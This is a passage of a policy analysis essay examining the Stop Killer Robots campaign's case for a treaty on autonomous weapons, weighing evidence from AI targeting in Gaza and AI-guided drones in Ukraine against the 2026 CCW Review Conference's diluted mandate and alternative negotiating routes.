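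The Financial Times reported the next day that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv. Analysts and officials feared that a jammed drone might attack any building in the city, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100.

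These reports make it considerably more likely that autonomous weapons are in use, but they do not prove it. Beskrestnov inferred what the drones were doing partly from the chaotic pattern of the damage, and other Ukrainians interpret the campaign differently. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting embassies. If he is right, people chose at least some of the targets, and the software may only have steered the drones there. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate terminal guidance, which is also compatible with people choosing the targets in advance. Debris from drones that air defences shot down has also damaged buildings in recent weeks. Investigators would probably need the software from a recovered drone to tell these explanations apart.

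### Three drones and one definition

If an operator locks a drone on to a tank and software finishes the flight, a person has selected the target. The drone therefore falls outside the campaign's definition, and the treaty would neither ban it nor regulate it as an autonomous weapon. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time someone may walk into its path and the operator may be unable to call off the attack, but the same is true of an artillery shell.

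It is unclear what counts as selecting a target. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, a soldier says enthusiastically that the software can spot a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square, when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who approves a square without being able to tell what is inside it is much like the officer in Gaza who approves a name. Also, if the software loses its lock on a tank behind smoke and picks up another one, the machine has selected a target, although nobody intended to use an autonomous weapon.

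A drone that searches an area for anything matching a tank is an autonomous weapon. The campaign would regulate it, provided that people could keep it under meaningful human control. The ban on targeting people presumably does not apply, because the sensors look for a machine, even though the strike may well kill the tank's crew.

The risk of hitting the wrong target depends heavily on the target profile. A profile limited to tanks would exclude nearly all civilian vehicles, although a drone could still hit the wrong army's tank, since Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet designs. But the software in NPR's test recognised vehicles in general, and its target was an ordinary car. A drone that searched a road for vehicles could easily hit a family. Its users might not be able to prevent this, which would bring the drone close to the campaign's ban on uncontrollable systems. A drone programmed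 to strike any building in Kyiv would clearly fall under that ban, even if its software had no profile of a person.

The campaign would ban a drone that searches for people, and presumably also the drones in Kokhanovskyy's test. Here too, some cases are borderline. A drone that searches for motorcycles uses the profile of an object, but its camera mostly captures the rider, and a drone that searches for warm shapes may not distinguish a man from an engine.

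Soldiers might also find the rule arbitrary, since it would let a drone hunt a tank but not the infantry walking behind it, even though a pilot could lawfully attack them with the same drone. Stop Killer Robots answers in its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) that digital dehumanisation is wrong for "civilian and military victims alike". States have not accepted this. The August 2026 briefing acknowledges that the states' draft does not address anti-personnel systems, so the draft would presumably apply the same rules to drones that hunt people as to drones that hunt tanks.

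## From the two wars to the demand for new law

The coalition cites Gaza and Ukraine to argue that states should start negotiations at once. It says that armies already use AI to find or attack targets, that civilians are suffering as a result, and that no specific rules prevent this. If states do nothing, it argues, what armies do now will become accepted practice. Neither van Rooijen nor the coalition presents the argument in quite this order, but nearly all of it appears in texts from her tenure.

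In her message in Stop Killer Robots' annual report for 2025, Van Rooijen writes that weak regulation of autonomous weapons, and of AI in the use of force more broadly, has let states and companies "develop, test, and deploy these technologies with minimal constraint". She links this to civilian harm and to the destruction of infrastructure, which she says has hampered healthcare and other essential services. Armies can also destroy hospitals without AI, and she names no attack or system, so it is hard to tell how much of the destruction she attributes to AI.

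In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Stop Killer Robots says that minimal human approval of machine-generated targets, as reported in Gaza, contributed directly to "massive and devastating harm to civilians". It adds that armies are deploying such targeting tools "without specific agreed rules" and that the principles some states have adopted are too weak and vague to help.

The claim about accepted practice is the least developed. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that campaigners warned, before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, that battlefield practice could shape the rules. According to Human Rights Watch, this might happen as states gradually accept less human judgement and treat a probability as a substitute for a legal assessment, so that the standard of civilian protection gradually falls.

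That is plausible but not automatic, because practice becomes customary international law only if states also accept it as law, and the objections of a large majority would count against such acceptance. The informal risk is probably greater, since an army that sees another approve targets in seconds without consequences has less reason to take longer itself.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the CCW expert group, told Reuters that if states wait, "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stop Killer Robots says in its August 2026 briefing that one year of negotiations would be enough, because states already have a text to start from.

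### Harm in Gaza, autonomy in Ukraine

The best evidence of harm comes from Gaza, but it concerns Lavender and Gospel, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Ukraine provides the best evidence of autonomy, though people there still seem to choose most targets. By the time states met in November, neither war had produced a well-documented case of autonomous weapons killing civilians in large numbers, which is chiefly what the treaty is meant to prevent. Even activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The December attacks on Kyiv may turn out to be such a case, if investigators can show that software chose the targets.

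Van Rooijen's wording makes this gap easy to miss. In the annual report, "these technologies" covers both autonomous weapons and other military AI, so harm from one supports the case for regulating the other. In her statement of 21 November 2026, she includes AI in the targeting cycle in "autonomous weapons technology", although the coalition's statements on Gaza distinguish the two. Under the coalition's definition, the treaty she wants would not have stopped Lavender, but a reader could easily conclude that it would have.

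The coalition could base its case for the treaty on preventing future harm. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. The coalition could similarly point to what drones in Ukraine can reportedly do, and to how little it might take to remove the pilot's approval. This argument would be less dramatic than the claim that autonomous weapons are already harming civilians, but it would fit the evidence better. The August briefing comes close to this argument with its statement that states "still have time to act".

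### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Israel all say that the law already covers these weapons. In 2024 Israel told the UN Secretary-General that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, fully applies to autonomous weapons and is sufficient for any future use of them in armed conflict. It added that international law does not require "human control", which in its view may help an army obey the law but is not an end in itself. Israel also holds that judging a weapon's legality requires knowing where an army means to use it and what role people will play, as well as what the weapon can do.

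This partly supports the coalition. If the law does not require human control, campaigners are right that this rule is missing, and the disagreement is over whether it is needed. But the point about context is a good one, because an autonomous weapon that is safe to use against ships in open sea might be indiscriminate in a port.

The United States set out a more practical case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes. It argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that weapons with autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. That is believable for terminal guidance, since a drone locked on to a truck will probably hit fewer bystanders than an unguided shell fired at the same truck, but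 it is weak evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

Gaza is a harder case for the coalition because existing law may well have forbidden much of what officers did, if they approved targets as hastily as Abraham's sources describe and accepted as many civilian deaths. The failure would then be one of compliance, and a government that ignores general rules might ignore specific ones too. The best reply is that specific rules are easier to enforce. Lawyers can argue for years over whether a precaution was "feasible", but if officers had to record their reasons for each target, investigators could check whether they had done so. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply that requirement to Lavender.

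Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, objects to presenting the options as a treaty or nothing. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he writes that some policymakers value political declarations and guidance because these can change behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. He is as worried about Ukraine as Stop Killer Robots is, but he thinks "ban or bust" rhetoric hides points on which states might already agree. The coalition replied to this kind of argument in February 2026, when it dismissed the guidelines expected from a summit on military AI as "unenforceable". Political declarations are unenforceable, but a treaty would also be unenforceable against the main military powers if they refused to join it.

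### War as a reason to refuse limits

The coalition treats battlefield use as a reason to regulate quickly. A government at war may conclude the opposite, because it has the most to lose from limits on a weapon that works. Autonomous weapons resist jamming and, as Blanchard notes, can also help make up for a shortage of soldiers, which matters a great deal to Ukraine.

In a 2025 submission on military AI, Ukraine said it develops the technology only to defend itself. It also warned that an arms race could produce fully autonomous weapons, that flawed target identification could increase civilian casualties, and that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with integrated AI. The coalition starts from similar premises, but Ukraine did not ask for a treaty. It listed the voluntary declarations it had joined and offered to take part in new initiatives. Not asking for a treaty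 is weak evidence that Ukraine opposes one, since the UN had asked mainly about uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. But Ukraine was also not among the 46 states that, by the coalition's count, had said by November 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

The coalition's proposed treaty would let Ukraine keep much of what it uses now. Ukraine would mainly have to give up autonomous drones that hunt soldiers, while Russia could keep them if it did not join. Moral arguments are unlikely to persuade a government in that position. It might respond more to the danger to its own cities, where drones that choose their own targets would threaten Ukrainian civilians far more than Russian ones.

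### The wider mandate and the "pipeline of harm"

The coalition recognises that its treaty would not cover everything it objects to. In the 2025 submission, it concedes that a treaty on autonomous weapons alone "may not be enough" and asks states to consider other legal instruments for AI in the use of force. Van Rooijen writes in her annual report message that the campaign has changed its mandate accordingly and now also works on AI-enabled targeting, decision support and, more generally, "the automation of harm by armed actors".

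She says the treaty remains the primary objective and that the additional work can advance it "by building momentum and pressure" on the negotiations. So the coalition talks about Gaza both to prevent harm from targeting software and because it hopes that alarm about that software will help win a treaty on something else. This is not improper, but it makes it more important for the coalition to say which harm each rule would prevent.

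Van Rooijen connects the old work and the new through what she calls "the pipeline of harm". It starts when personal data is collected without informed consent and ends with autonomous weapons. In between, governments or companies misuse the data for control, and it is fed into algorithms that can eventually target individuals. She does not want the coalition to become expert in every stage, but she thinks people who work on civilian or military AI should stop treating the two as separate subjects.

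In Abraham's account, Lavender fits most of van Rooijen's description because it turns surveillance data into scores that help put people on a target list. But the process ends with an air crew rather than an autonomous weapon. This suggests that the endpoint matters less than the description implies, since most of the damage to human judgement happens before the crew takes off.

The idea fits Ukraine less well. The software in the drone that NPR saw learned to recognise vehicles from combat footage, and stricter consent rules for personal data would not have affected it. The pipeline describes weapons and software that single out particular people, not a drone that looks for tanks or one that attacks any building it can find.

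States may be able to intervene before a target list exists. Privacy International (2026) asked them to pass data protection laws that specify which personal data their militaries may process, on what legal basis and with what oversight. Van Rooijen reports that Stop Killer Robots has also begun to approach investors. In 2025 it worked with the Italian firm Etica Funds to launch a statement through which investors can back a treaty.

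### A moratorium and a halt

The wider mandate led to concrete demands in June 2026, when states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. In a briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch said it was joining Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Both groups also wanted states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force. The wording of these demands comes from Human Rights Watch, and Stop Killer Robots made its own statement to the meeting's twelfth session.

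The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions. They would have to keep unreliable data, and data gathered in breach of human rights, out of targeting. People would have to retain meaningful control, which includes limiting the speed and number of decisions to what a human mind can handle. States would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions were not automated in practice with only nominal human approval, and that people could predict, explain and trace what the systems did.

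These conditions address what officers described in Gaza much more directly than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. A 20-second check that a target is male would fail nearly all of them. But the words "as the basis for" leave the IDF a way around them. The IDF says a listing in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target, so it could claim the software was never the basis for a decision and carry on as before. Outsiders could not test that claim without the transparency the campaigners also want. Privacy International's version is harder to evade, because it would suspend AI "for the use of force" and gives decision-support systems as an example.

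The moratorium might also have odd effects in Ukraine. Read broadly, it would apply to software that marks a possible target for a pilot to approve. Human Rights Watch's briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, for which the organization seeks a separate treaty. If states adopted the moratorium before the treaty, they would have to switch off software that advises a pilot, while no new rule would yet apply to drones that operate without one. The campaigners do not intend this, and states could avoid it by applying the moratorium to both kinds of system.

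The joint civil society statement issued the same month addresses companies as well as governments. According to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, the signatories ask technology companies not to sell, service or export AI decision-support systems for military "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. They want states to stop using AI tools, including large language models, in military targeting and to disclose how they use AI in hostilities now. They do not believe technical safeguards alone can make the systems safe in current military contexts. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, lists the conditions, some of them technical, under which states could lift the moratorium.

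Israel's position is hard to reconcile with either demand. In its 2025 submission on military AI, Israel asked for an "incremental approach" and said states should not stigmatise technologies that may help armies obey the law. It also supported legal reviews and a "responsible chain of human command and control". The approval process the IDF describes for its targets would meet that standard even if some people in the chain gave the target little thought.

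### What the argument achieved in Geneva

The November 2026 Review Conference was the best chance so far to secure a negotiating mandate. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations beforehand. Van Rooijen told Newsweek that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favoured a binding instrument and that only about a dozen opposed one, among them the United States, Israel and Russia.

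Her claim about the majority is sound, but the coalition's figures measure different things. It counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument. Some of these must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties, several of them opposed. Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 supporters, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A smaller group, just over 70 states in August, had said it was ready to negotiate from the rolling text. In her annual report message, van Rooijen writes that "the majority of States" had expressed that readiness. By August this was narrowly true of CCW parties (66 of 128), but not of all states.

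Opposition to binding rules also extended beyond the three governments she named. In September, Turkey told the expert group that its work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan and South Korea had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States asked for five more years of work on optional guidelines. Løvold describes how the text was cut back over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two on Saturday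 morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and an hour and a half later they had been removed.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group is to report in 2028. Delegates could draft much the same rules under this mandate as under a mandate to negotiate. But they have not committed to making the rules binding, and Russia or the United States can veto that later. A Brazilian diplomat said supporters gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

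Van Rooijen responded that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", while the coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took comfort that a protocol "at least" remained possible. Van Rooijen's view seems more accurate, since expert talks on "elements of an instrument" were already under way and the new mandate offers little beyond an instrument whose legal force is unknown.

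It is hard to say how much the two wars helped the campaign. The number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026, while reports about AI in Ukraine, Gaza and then Iran accumulated. But the expert group's mandate was due to expire in 2026, which gave governments another reason to take a position. Russia and Israel, whose conduct supplies much of the coalition's evidence, did not change their positions.

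### A conference that one state cannot block

In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots had already described a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal to negotiate a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority (currently at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference must follow. States outside the convention could also attend.

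The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would be just enough to convene a conference by majority vote, and the support in Geneva suggests that more could join them. But endorsing a text in a joint statement is easier than voting for a conference that Washington and Moscow oppose. Some governments may also want to wait until 2028 to see what the new mandate achieves. Even if a majority voted to convene the conference, delegates would still have to decide how to adopt a treaty. If they kept to the CCW's practice of consensus, Russia could attend and block the text.

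States could also move negotiations out of the CCW. The Future of Life Institute urges them to "take the issue elsewhere" in the full title of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The General Assembly is one possibility, since no single state has a veto there and 164 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025. But that resolution only encouraged the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", so not all 164 would necessarily support a treaty process in the General Assembly. Israel has warned that initiatives outside the CCW would fragment the debate. The coalition says starting negotiations matters more than where they take place.

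By either route, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. If Russia, Israel and Ukraine stayed out, it would not directly restrict any of the armies whose conduct the coalition cites. The coalition wants willing states to go ahead regardless. In November 2025, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the governments ready to negotiate included some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, so the treaty could restrain some countries that might otherwise build them. Its effect on states that stayed out would depend on how much stigma it created.
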